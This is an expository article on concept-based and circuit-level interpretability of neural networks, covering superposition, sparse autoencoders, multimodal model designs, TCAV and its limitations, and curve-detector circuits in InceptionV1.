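# Concept-based and circuit-level explanations of neural networks, and why they are usually built for a single modality

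## Activations, concepts, circuits and the ways to join images with text

Concept-based and circuit-level explanations are two approaches to interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A concept-based explanation identifies properties that a network represents and uses and that a person would recognise, such as "striped" or "someone's last name". A circuit-level explanation identifies the internal parts that compute an answer and the connections between them. Researchers developed both mainly on networks with a single modality, meaning one kind of input or output, such as images or text. Many current models handle images and text together, but these have been studied less. Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) found in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* that the field understands substantially less about models that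 combine modalities than about language models.

Researchers can record every neuron in a network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input they like, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out. But they lack an understandable description of the numbers they record.

### Activation vectors and directions

A neural network works in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list a layer produces for a given input is its activation. Researchers treat an activation of d numbers as a vector, or a point in d-dimensional space. A neuron is one coordinate of such a vector. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the main vector has 512 numbers.

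The obvious way to read an activation is one neuron at a time. A more general way is to look for directions, each of which may mix many neurons. On this view an activation x is a weighted sum

x = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

where each w is a direction of length one that stands for some property of the input, and each a is the strength of that property. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give several reasons to expect this. In some models that represent words as vectors, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" lands near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. There is also an argument from how networks are built. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a property stored along a direction in a single step, whereas a property stored in some more tangled form would take several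 layers to recover. None of this proves that every concept is a direction. It does make directions a sensible place to look, and a concept activation vector, a direction that separates examples with a concept from examples without it, is the simplest tool for looking.

Room seems to be short, though. A space with d dimensions holds only d directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably has to keep track of far more than 512 properties. The proposed answer is superposition: the network uses directions that are only nearly at right angles, and the number of those grows exponentially with d. The cost shows up when a later layer reads property k back by taking the dot product with its direction:

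wₖ·x = aₖ + Σⱼ aⱼ(wₖ·wⱼ), with j running over all the other properties.

The sum on the right is interference. It is zero when the other properties are absent, so superposition is useful when properties are sparse, meaning only a few are present in any one input.

Elhage and colleagues tested this by training a tiny network to compress five artificial properties of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. The last step was a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. When the properties were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the directions in each pair opposite each other. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a dot product of about 0.31, and the others about −0.81.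 The ReLU can remove the negative interference, but the positive interference remains as noise.

Superposition would explain why many single neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, cite a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and car fronts, and describe one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If a layer stores more properties than it has neurons, some neurons must help represent more than one property. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) spells out this pigeonhole argument.

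Superposition may not fully explain why a single neuron responds to several properties. Bricken and colleagues consider one on/off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive properties, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one property, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron even though nothing is in superposition. Elhage and colleagues also call it "very unclear" how far their toy-model results carry over to real networks.

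### Inside a transformer

Most current language models, and most models that join images with text, are transformers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out to reverse-engineer these networks, much as a programmer might turn compiled software back into readable source code. Circuit researchers generally work from their account.

A transformer first cuts its input into tokens. For text these are words or pieces of words, and for images they usually stand for small square patches. An embedding step turns each token into a vector. From then on every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. Layers come in pairs, an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Leaving out some rescaling, each pair does the following:

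x ← x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x ← x + MLP(x)

Because layers only add to the vector, the final vector is the sum of the original embedding and all the layers' additions. A researcher can therefore ask how much of the result came from any one part.

Attention heads move information between positions. For position i, a head computes weights Aᵢⱼ over the positions j that it can draw on (in a language model, position i itself and the earlier ones), and its output is O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V xⱼ, where V and O are learned matrices. The weights determine which positions the information comes from, while V and O determine what is copied and in what form. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function such as the ReLU to each resulting neuron, and multiplies by another matrix. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts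 the vector at each position into logits, which are scores for every item in the vocabulary. A higher logit means that the model gives that item a higher probability of being the next token.

The residual stream has no natural axes, because rotating it and adjusting every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect any single coordinate of the stream to mean anything. MLP neurons do have natural axes, since the non-linear function acts on each neuron individually, but they are often polysemantic. In both cases, researchers need a method for finding directions other than the coordinates themselves.

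### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most common such method. It is a small network, separate from the model under study, that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, use this version:

encoder: c = ReLU(Mx + b)

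decoder: x̂ = Mᵀc = Σᵢ cᵢfᵢ

training loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

Here x is an activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, and fᵢ is the i-th row of the matrix M, with its length fixed at one. Each row is a direction, and cᵢ is how active that direction is on the input. The first term of the loss penalises bad reconstruction. The second adds up the entries of c, which pushes most of them to zero. Raising α gives fewer active entries but a worse reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues use separate encoder and decoder matrices and treat the constant terms slightly differently, but the idea is the same. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on eight billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, and studied a dictionary with 4,096 entries most closely.

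Researchers use "feature" for a dictionary entry together with its direction and its activation on a given input. Transcoders also have features, but they learn to reproduce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Features have no names after training. To name them, Cunningham and colleagues showed GPT-4 passages on which a feature was active and had it write a description. They then had a language model predict the feature's activations on other text from the description alone, and scored the description by the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The descriptions of the first five features in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11 ("actions performed by a subject or object"), 0.55 (words beginning with "w"), 0.57 and 0.19.

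In the early layers, these features still scored well above single neurons and other standard decompositions on average, but the advantage had nearly disappeared by the final layer. A feature is therefore best regarded as a candidate for a concept, and how well the two match must be checked case by case. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description after the fact.

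### What the two kinds of explanation claim

A concept explanation claims that a network represents a property and that the network's output depends on it. Cunningham and colleagues checked both claims for a feature that responds to apostrophes. The feature's activations on text support the first claim. To test the second, they removed the feature from the residual stream and measured the change in the logits. The largest drop was for "s", the letter that follows the apostrophe in "let's" or in a possessive. Without this test, they would have known only that information about apostrophes was present, because a network can carry information that it never uses for the task.

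Circuit explanations are more demanding. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that carries out a particular task, so the explanation has to include the route from input to output and what happens along it, not just a list of important parts. Lin and colleagues make this distinction in their 2025 survey when they review causal tracing, a family of experiments that disturb one component at a time to see whether the answer changes. Researchers had already used causal tracing to find influential layers in models that answer questions about images, but not to extract the connected sub-graph that would count as a circuit. Lin and colleagues called extracting such circuits from multimodal models an open problem.

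The two approaches can also complement each other. A circuit made of attention heads shows where information travels but may not show what the information is. If the circuit is made of sparse-autoencoder features instead, each step has at least a tentative label. Cunningham and colleagues tried this on a small scale, starting from a feature that predicts a closing parenthesis and looking for the features in earlier layers that cause it to activate.

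### Three ways to join images with text

How far any of this transfers to images and text together depends on how a model joins them. Three designs matter here.

Contrastive models encode each modality with a separate network and compare the resulting vectors. The standard example is CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images with accompanying text (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). One encoder turns an image into a vector, and another turns a text into a vector of the same length. Both encoders started from random weights. For a batch of N matching pairs, training computes all N × N cosine similarities (the cosine of the angle between two vectors), raises the N that belong to true pairs and lowers the other N² − N. CLIP outputs similarity scores, not text or images. Its image and text vectors share a space but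 stay in separate regions of it, which is known as the modality gap.

Adapter models connect a pretrained image encoder to a language model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes one such model, LLaVA. A CLIP encoder turns an image into a grid of vectors, and a single matrix W converts each of them into a vector the same size as the word vectors of the language model Vicuna. These image tokens are placed in the input sequence with the words. Liu and colleagues kept the image encoder frozen throughout training. They first trained only W, on 595,000 captioned images, and then trained W and Vicuna together on 158,000 examples of questions and instructions about images.

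Native multimodal models process text and images in one transformer from the start of training and can generate both. *Emu3* (2024) describes one with 8 billion parameters. A tokenizer converts a 512 by 512 pixel image into 4,096 discrete tokens from a codebook of 32,768, and the transformer learns to predict the next token, whether it represents text or part of an image. The tokenizer, however, was trained separately.

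The phrase "jointly trained" does little to distinguish these designs. Radford and colleagues use it for CLIP's two encoders, and *Emu3* uses it for a single transformer. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) applies "joint training" to InternVL3, an adapter model whose developers kept training its pretrained image encoder after connecting it to a language model. LLaVA's developers use "end-to-end" for a model whose image encoder stayed frozen throughout. Asking which weights changed while the training data contained both images and text distinguishes the designs better.

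Gemma 3, an open model family from Google DeepMind, falls between LLaVA and Emu3 by that test. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the versions that accept images share one pretrained encoder, SigLIP, which stayed frozen while the language model trained. That makes Gemma 3 an adapter model. But its decoder, the part that produces text, was pretrained on images mixed with text, whereas Vicuna was a finished language model before it received any image tokens. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the encoder divides an image into 4,096 patches, averaging reduces them to 256 vectors, and a linear projection feeds these to the decoder, which has 34 blocks in the 4-billion-parameter version.

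Newer designs make these categories even harder to separate. Gemma 4 12B has no image encoder and passes patches of pixels straight to the decoder, according to *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026). Removing the encoder is not enough to make a model native in the sense that Emu3 is, because Emu3 also produces images.

### What an explanation needs

For any model, a concept-based or circuit-level explanation needs four things: examples that define a concept, units in which to express the explanation, a counterfactual input, and a way to measure the effect on the output. A counterfactual input matches the original except for the property under study, which is altered so that the correct answer changes. An experiment by Cunningham and colleagues includes all four.

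They gave Pythia-410M sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the right continuation is "Bob". The counterfactual sentence had "Vanessa" in Bob's place. The units were sparse-autoencoder features in one layer, which took whatever meaning they had from the text that activated them. Using activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another run, they changed the residual stream at each position i of the original sentence to

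xᵢ′ = xᵢ + Σⱼ (c̄ᵢⱼ − cᵢⱼ)fⱼ

where cᵢⱼ is the activation of feature j in the original run, c̄ᵢⱼ its activation in the counterfactual run, and j runs over the features chosen for patching. To read the effect they measured how far the patched model's predictions still were from those for the Vanessa sentence, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Patching a fairly small number of features brought the predictions closer than patching the same number of principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

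Neither that formula nor the autoencoder's loss refers to text, so both would apply unchanged to activations from an image. The four ingredients are harder to transfer to images.

Photographs of striped things and sentences containing the word "striped" both define a concept, but not necessarily the same one inside a network. Lin and colleagues count the need for labelled data and a separately trained classifier each time as the main drawback of testing for concepts this way in multimodal models. The units also differ between text and images. A short name may fill a single text token, while each of Gemma 3's image tokens is an average of 16 neighbouring patches, and a dog in the foreground will spread over many of these tokens. A dictionary learned from text activations may reconstruct image activations badly.

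Counterfactuals are probably even harder for images. Swapping Bob for Vanessa changes one word and, if both names have the same number of tokens, leaves every other position aligned. The patching formula requires this alignment because it subtracts position by position. Replacing a man with a woman in a photograph alters outlines, shadows and some of the background, and can change image tokens unrelated to the question.

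LLaVA and Gemma 3 produce text, so researchers can measure an intervention's effect on their logits whether or not the question includes an image. For CLIP, they can measure only the change in a similarity score. When Emu3 draws a woman instead of a man, the difference is spread over thousands of image tokens, so there is no single logit for "woman" to measure.

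## Concept activation vectors in an image classifier

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) measures whether a concept such as "striped" influences a classifier's decisions. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* as an alternative to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output for a single image. A saliency map for one photograph of a cat might highlight the ears, but someone would have to look through many such maps to find out whether ears matter for cats in general. Saliency maps also don't let users test a concept they choose themselves. TCAV gives one number for a whole class, and users can pick the concept after training.

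### From example images to a score

The user first collects images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random images. Neither set has to come from the network's training data, and the concept doesn't have to be one of its classes. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures from an image search engine.

Next, the user runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer. In a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, a layer's activation is a grid with a width, a height and a number of channels, which the user must flatten into one long vector. A linear classifier then learns to separate the activations of the striped images from those of the random images. Its boundary is a hyperplane, the many-dimensional version of a flat surface. The concept activation vector (CAV) v has length one and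 is perpendicular to this boundary, pointing to the striped side.

The third step uses images of the class under study, such as zebras. Write f(x) for the activation that image x produces at the chosen layer, and hₖ for the rest of the network, which turns that activation into the logit for class k. The sensitivity of the logit to the concept is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim (ε→0) [hₖ(f(x) + εv) − hₖ(f(x))] / ε = ∇hₖ(f(x)) · v

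If S(x) is positive, moving the activation slightly towards "striped" raises the zebra logit. This change to the activation replaces a counterfactual input, such as a zebra image with the stripes edited out.

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which the derivative is positive:

TCAV score = (number of class-k images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class-k images)

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, the CAV is (0.8, 0.6), and there are five zebra images:

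| Image | Gradient of the zebra logit | Derivative along the CAV | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.8 | yes |
| B | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.1 | yes |
| C | (−1, 1) | −0.2 | no |
| D | (0, 2) | 1.2 | yes |
| E | (−0.5, 0) | −0.4 | no |

Three of the five derivatives are positive, so the score is 3/5. Image B's 0.1 counts as much as image D's 1.2, because the score measures only how often the direction helps the class. A concept with a tiny but consistently positive effect can therefore score 1. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could account for the size of the derivatives.

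### Testing for meaningless directions

A linear classifier will produce a direction for any two sets of images, even random ones. To guard against meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues train the classifier many times, typically 500, with a different batch of random images each time, and compute a TCAV score for every run. They then apply a two-sided t-test, with a stricter threshold to allow for testing two hypotheses, and drop any concept whose mean score does not differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, for example, they dropped "dotted" even though it had a high score for zebras.

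Others, including Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) in *Explaining Explainability*, compare the concept's scores with those of random CAVs, which come from classifiers trained to tell one set of random images from another. This seems safer than comparing them with 0.5, because a derivative of exactly zero counts as "not positive", so the scores of meaningless directions may not average 0.5.

Either test is fairly easy to pass. If the scores from 500 runs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of their mean is about 0.009, so a mean of 0.53 is more than three standard errors above 0.5. A badly chosen set of concept images could also pass every time, because the procedure that Kim and colleagues describe changes the random images from run to run but keeps the concept images the same.

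### Zebras, captions and retinas

Kim and colleagues applied the method to two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. For many comparisons they used relative CAVs, in which examples of related concepts replace the random images. A relative CAV for stripes might separate striped textures from dotted and meshed ones. For zebras, "striped" was the most important concept in all the CAVs that passed the significance test. The networks were also sensitive to red for fire engines, to Siberian huskies for dogsleds and to arms for dumbbells. Some results pointed to bias. "Female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and a racial category was highly relevant to "ping-pong ball".

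These findings are plausible, but that is weak evidence when nobody knows what the network relies on. Kim and colleagues therefore built a test in which they could find out. They wrote a caption into each picture of a zebra, cab or cucumber and trained four networks on versions of the data with different amounts of caption noise. At a noise level of 0.3, each picture had a 30% chance of carrying a random word instead of the right one. The captions were part of the image's pixels, so the test still involved only one modality.

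They then tested each network on images without captions. Accuracy should stay high if the network had relied on the picture and fall if it had relied on the caption. For cabs, accuracy on these images indicated that the networks relied on the picture at every noise level, and the TCAV score was higher for the picture than for the caption. For cucumbers, both accuracy on these images and the TCAV score for the picture rose with the noise level. The test covered only four networks and three classes, but it is much better evidence than the zebra result.

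Kim and colleagues also showed saliency maps from these networks to 50 online workers and asked how much the picture and the caption mattered. The workers answered correctly 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. They never saw TCAV scores, so the experiment didn't test how well people interpret those.

The medical test used a network that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, on a scale from 0 to 4. For the most severe grade, TCAV scores were high for the signs doctors look for and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, the score was high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. This fits the network's tendency to rate grade 1 cases as grade 2. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to reduce the weight the model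 gives to this type of aneurysm. Kim and colleagues don't report making that change, so the link between the aneurysms and the errors remains a reasonable guess.

### Layers, entangled concepts and location

A CAV belongs to one layer, whereas users usually want to know about the whole model. Nicolson and colleagues asked when two CAVs for the same concept, v₁ in an earlier layer and v₂ in a later one, would have the same effect. If F is the function that takes activations from the earlier layer to the later one, the requirement for every activation a is

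F(a + v₁) = F(a) + v₂

They proved that a smooth F can satisfy this only if it is the sum of a linear part, a constant and a part that repeats with period v₁. A trained network is very unlikely to have that form. When they searched for the best v₂ for "striped" in ResNet-50, another image classifier, some mismatch always remained.

This affects the scores. In ResNet-50, results from a late layer suggested that stripes count in favour of "tiger" and "leopard", while results from earlier layers suggested that they have no influence, even though linear classifiers could detect stripes with over 96% accuracy in every layer tested. To measure how common such conflicts are, Nicolson and colleagues defined a consistency score that is 1 when a concept falls on the same side of the random baseline in all layers and 0 when the layers split evenly. The average was 0.87 for 16 concepts and 6 classes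 in ResNet-50, but 14% of the consistency scores were 0.5 or lower, meaning that at least a quarter of the layers gave the opposite result from the rest. They recommend computing CAVs in several layers, which will expose a conflict but won't show which layer's result is correct.

Another problem is that a CAV may pick up more than the label on its images describes. This may have happened in Kim and colleagues' own work. When they sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement and studied it with Elements, a dataset of computer-generated images in which they control the colour, texture, shape and position of every object. In one version, triangles were the only red shapes. The colour red received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although it should have been irrelevant. The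 network made no errors on the 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it was probably not using red at all.

The five zebra images above show how this can happen. Suppose the layer's first coordinate stands for red and its second for triangles, and the CAV for "red" is (0.8, 0.6) because the two occur together in the data. Image D has the gradient (0, 2), so the class logit doesn't depend on red. The logit's derivative along the "red" CAV is still 1.2, all of it from the triangle coordinate.

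Nicolson and colleagues recommend using cosine similarity to find such overlaps between the CAVs of related concepts. In Elements, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" became more similar as the two concepts occurred together more often. CAVs for different colours often had negative similarity, so the CAV for "red" also encoded "not blue" and "not green".

Location can also become part of a concept. If all the striped objects in the example images are on the left, the CAV may represent "striped on the left". In a convolutional network, a user can check this by reshaping the CAV to match the layer's grid and measuring the vector's length at each position. Nicolson and colleagues used this effect to show that one network's response to stripes depended on where they were. The network had learned the class "striped triangles on the left". CAVs for stripes on the left had high scores, while the scores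 for stripes on the right often didn't differ significantly from random.

Their skin cancer example is perhaps the most worrying result for anyone who wants to use TCAV in practice. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and tested 12 clinical concepts that experts had labelled. The classifiers behind the CAVs were only 50–65% accurate when the negative examples were random images, and 60–75% accurate when they were images in which experts had marked the concept as absent. The TCAV scores still looked sensible, because many agreed across layers and concepts for irregular signs had high scores for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect.

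In the similarity check, however, the CAV for regular vascular structures trained with the second set of negatives was closest to the CAV for irregular vascular structures, its opposite, probably because the two shared negative images. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could give meaningful scores. So scores that pass a significance test and agree with medical knowledge may still come from directions that don't represent the concept.

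### The unstable sign count

Even with a good set of concept images, counting signs throws away information. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) analyse the consequences in *α-TCAV*. A CAV comes from a limited number of examples, so every derivative calculated from it contains some error. For a single image, they model the estimated derivative as a normal distribution with mean μ, the true value, and variance σ²/N, where N is the number of examples. The chance that the estimate is positive is then

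P(S > 0) = Φ(√N · μ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If μ is zero, the probability is one half for every N. More examples make the derivative more precise, but the image's vote remains a coin flip. If μ is small, the vote settles down slowly. With μ/σ = 0.05, the probability of a positive vote is about 62% with 40 examples and 84% with 400.

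The usual remedy is to split the examples into s groups, fit a CAV to each and average the scores. The average is steadier, but each CAV now rests on fewer examples and is noisier. Schnoor and colleagues instead fit one CAV to all the examples and replace each yes-or-no vote with a gradual one:

α-TCAV score = average of Φ(κ · S(x)/τ(x)) over the images of the class

Here τ(x) is the standard error of the derivative for image x, calculated from the image's gradient and the covariance of the CAV. The constant κ sets how sharp the vote is, and a very large κ gives the original TCAV score. With κ = 1, each vote is the probability that the true derivative is positive, given the normal model and no prior preference for any value. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score has the same mean as the average over s groups, and its variance is no larger.

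If each coordinate of the CAV in the zebra example has an independent standard error of 0.2 and κ = 1, image B's vote falls from 1 to 0.76 and image C's rises from 0 to 0.24. The other three votes hardly change. The total happens to stay at 0.60, but a slight change in the CAV can no longer switch B's or C's vote between 0 and 1.

This fixes the instability, but the score still doesn't measure effect size. Doubling an image's gradient doubles both S(x) and τ(x), so the vote stays the same. A tiny effect still gets a vote close to 1 if it is estimated very precisely.

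Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on a network that classifies birds, using ten attributes and ten species, and drew 250 fresh samples of examples for each setting. The original TCAV score was consistently the most variable, and the version that matches the grouped average had the lowest variance. The ranking of the concepts barely changed, so earlier conclusions about clear-cut cases such as stripes and zebras are probably safe. The choice of example images could matter much more. An attribute may be common in some species and rare in others, so a CAV fitted to all the examples together can partly reflect species, and smoothing does not correct this. CAVs that gave each species equal weight sometimes produced quite different scores.

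### Finding concepts without labels, or building them in

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of. Ghorbani and colleagues introduced Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE) in 2019 to find candidate concepts automatically. According to Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023) in *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, ACE cuts the images of a class into segments along boundaries of colour and brightness, at several levels of detail. It pads each segment to a rectangle with the average pixel value, enlarges it to the size of a full image, and feeds it to the network. A clustering algorithm then groups segments with similar activations, and each group becomes a candidate concept with its own TCAV score. A person still has to look at the examples in each group and decide what they have in common, as with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

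CRAFT, which Fel and colleagues published in 2023, also starts from image crops but factorises their activations into concept vectors instead of clustering them.

Working with crops ties these methods to images. An enlarged piece of a photograph is still an image that the network can process, and adjacent pixels of similar colour often belong to the same object. Text has no obvious equivalent. One can cut a phrase out of a sentence but cannot enlarge it to the length of the sentence, and words such as "not" mean little without their neighbours. The clustering step would work on activations of any kind, but the inputs would have to be prepared differently.

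Cropping can cause problems for images too. Posada-Moreno and colleagues work on industrial quality control, where a small hole in a metal part may be normal and a larger one a defect. Enlarging a crop destroys that distinction. Cutting along visible edges also removes a feature's surroundings, and the padding can introduce new patterns. Their alternative, SPACE, preserves scale by cutting images into squares, keeping those that matter most to the network's decision, and repeating each one to fill the frame. They report better results than with ACE on three industrial datasets, though SPACE is even more specific to images.

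Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, instead build concepts into the network. The model first predicts a list of concepts that people have defined, and then predicts the class from that list. Users can read the predicted concepts directly, without having to search for a direction afterwards. The drawback is that people must choose the concepts and label examples before training, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues later found a way to add a bottleneck to a trained model. Naming a concept also doesn't guarantee that the model has learned to detect it. Nicolson and colleagues cite work by Raman and colleagues in which such models sometimes predicted a concept from parts of the image far from the relevant object.

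### The same formula for reviews and brain recordings

The derivative S(x) requires an activation, a direction and an output, which are available in any neural network. Researchers have therefore used TCAV well beyond images when they could find new examples to define the concepts.

For text, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) created *CEBaB*, a dataset for checking explanations against the actual effect of changing a concept. They started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to rewrite them, changing one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keeping everything else the same. Each aspect could be positive, negative or absent. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes a review with terrible lobster, and its rating falls from four stars to two. The dataset has 15,089 texts. Five people labeled the aspects in each one, and the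 majority label matched the intended change for 99% of the edits.

These pairs are counterfactual inputs in the full sense. For a classifier that predicts star ratings, the true effect of a concept on one review is

effect = output for the edited review − output for the original review

An explanation method has to estimate this effect without seeing the edited review, and its error is the distance between its estimate and the true value. The concepts affected the classifiers' predictions. Abraham and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to predict the ratings. Changing a review's description of the food from negative to positive raised BERT's prediction by 1.90 stars on average, compared with a difference of 1.84 stars in the human ratings.

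TCAV did poorly when Abraham and colleagues tested it using the derivatives themselves, one for each possible rating, rather than the share of positive ones. It was little or no better than random guessing at predicting the direction of the effect, across all the models and tasks they tried. It predicted the size of the effect well when the classifier had to separate only good reviews from bad ones, but did worse than random with three or five categories. The strongest method overall was a simple baseline that finds a different review with the desired combination of aspects and uses the classifier's output for that review in place of the output for the edited one.

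The comparison slightly favored the baseline, which had information about which change to predict, while TCAV gives the same answer whether the food goes from bad to good or from good to unmentioned. TCAV also relies on derivatives, which describe the effect of very small changes, and rewriting a review is a large change. Abraham and colleagues say they don't fully understand why TCAV struggled. Still, people who read a TCAV score usually want to know what would happen if the concept changed, and on this evidence the derivatives predict that poorly. No one had checked this for the zebras, because doing so would have required photographs of the same animals without stripes.

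*Concept-Based Explainability for an EEG Transformer Model* (Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The network it explains is based on BENDR, a model trained on a large collection of unlabelled recordings. Despite the title, this network leaves out BENDR's transformer and uses only its convolutional part.

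It was hard to decide what should count as a concept, because few people could recognise one in a set of 19 wavy lines. Madsen and colleagues took some concepts from recordings in which experts had marked events such as epileptic discharges and eye movements. They defined others by anatomy and frequency, such as alpha activity (8 to 12 cycles per second) in the motor cortex. For these, they estimated which brain areas had produced the signals in about 70 hours of resting-state recordings, then looked for four-second windows in which one area departed most from its usual activity in a given frequency band.

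They also replaced the t-test for significance with a Mann-Whitney test, which uses ranks, because the TCAV scores clearly didn't follow a normal distribution. They compared the concept's scores with those of 50 random sets.

For a network that detects seizures, two kinds of periodic epileptic discharge had high scores in nearly all the layers tested. For a network that distinguishes movements of the left and right fist, alpha activity in the right hemisphere's sensory and motor cortex had positive scores for the left fist in all five layers. The same area in the left hemisphere had negative or insignificant scores, and the primary visual cortex had no significant effect on either side. This is consistent with each hemisphere mainly controlling the opposite side of the body.

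Madsen and colleagues had no equivalent of the rewritten reviews, so their evidence, like the zebra result, is that the scores match what an expert would expect. In one of their checks, the fist movements came from one collection of recordings and the negative examples, which were random windows, came from another, so the CAVs may partly have captured differences in equipment or patients. This concern applies less to the anatomical concepts, because their windows and much of the random data came from the same hospital's recordings.

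Madsen and colleagues left the TCAV formula unchanged, and most of their work went into the examples. They could not use photographs of stripes or restaurant reviews because their network accepts only 20-channel signals.

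## The first circuits, in an image classifier and in GPT-2

TCAV treats everything between the chosen layer and the output as one function. It can show that "striped" counts in favour of "zebra", but not how the network detects stripes or which later neurons use them. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied those steps neuron by neuron and weight by weight. They made three claims, which they called speculative: that networks consist largely of neurons, or other directions in activation space, that respond to things people can understand; that the weights between them form understandable circuits; and that different networks develop similar ones.

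Their examples came from InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. The best-studied example is a family of ten neurons in an early layer that respond to curves.

### Ten neurons that respond to curves

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) used synthesised images as one source of evidence that certain neurons detect curves. To make each image, an optimisation procedure follows the gradient of one neuron's activation, adjusting the pixels until the neuron fires as strongly as possible. For these neurons the result was always a curve, even when the researchers also optimised for variety among the images. This evidence is causal because everything in such an image is there because it made the neuron fire more. But it covers only the strongest activations, and a neuron could respond more weakly to something else.

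Cammarata and colleagues therefore looked at ordinary photographs too. For one of the ten neurons, a researcher who couldn't see the activations sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves with the wrong orientation and images without a curve. Strong activations reliably went with curves. But the neuron fired in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the images that made it fire weakly had no curve that he had noticed. Weighted by activation, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output. Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. When they traced which earlier neurons had caused the activation, they found faint curves in many of the doubtful cases, but the photographs alone don't rule out some other function.

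Rotating the photographs gave cleaner results. As the activation of one neuron fell, the activation of the neuron for the next orientation rose. The researchers also drew curves with a chosen radius and orientation, and some of these drawings raised activations to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference. But barely visible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes changed an activation by several standard deviations, so the detectors are fragile.

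The ten neurons also left gaps in the range of orientations. *Curve Detectors* attributes part of this to other neurons that respond to curves in two orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later used sparse autoencoders to find features that fill gaps between the neurons, so even in this clear case, single neurons were not the complete set of units.

### Reading the weights and rebuilding the neurons

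Knowing what a neuron responds to doesn't explain how it does so. In a convolutional network, the answer lies in small grids of weights. Before the ReLU, the activation of a neuron at position (p, q) is

b + Σ W_c(i, j) · a_c(p + i, q + j)

where b is a constant, a_c is the activation of neuron c in the previous layer, and the sum runs over all those neurons and over the offsets (i, j) within the grid. The curve detectors use 5 × 5 grids, so 25 weights connect each earlier neuron to each later one. Because the offsets are positions in the image, a researcher can look at the grid as a picture.

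Olah and colleagues looked at the weights from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. Where the earlier and later neurons preferred the same orientation, the positive weights formed a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. A simplified 3 × 3 version for an arch might look like this:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | +2 | −1 |
| +2 | −1 | +2 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 |

If the earlier neuron fires with strength 1 at the three positions along the arch and nowhere else, the sum is 6. If it fires at all nine positions, as it might for a repeating texture, the sum is 0. So the later neuron responds when small pieces of curve line up along a larger one. Earlier detectors for the opposite orientation had negative weights along the arch, and the whole pattern of weights rotated with the later neuron's orientation.

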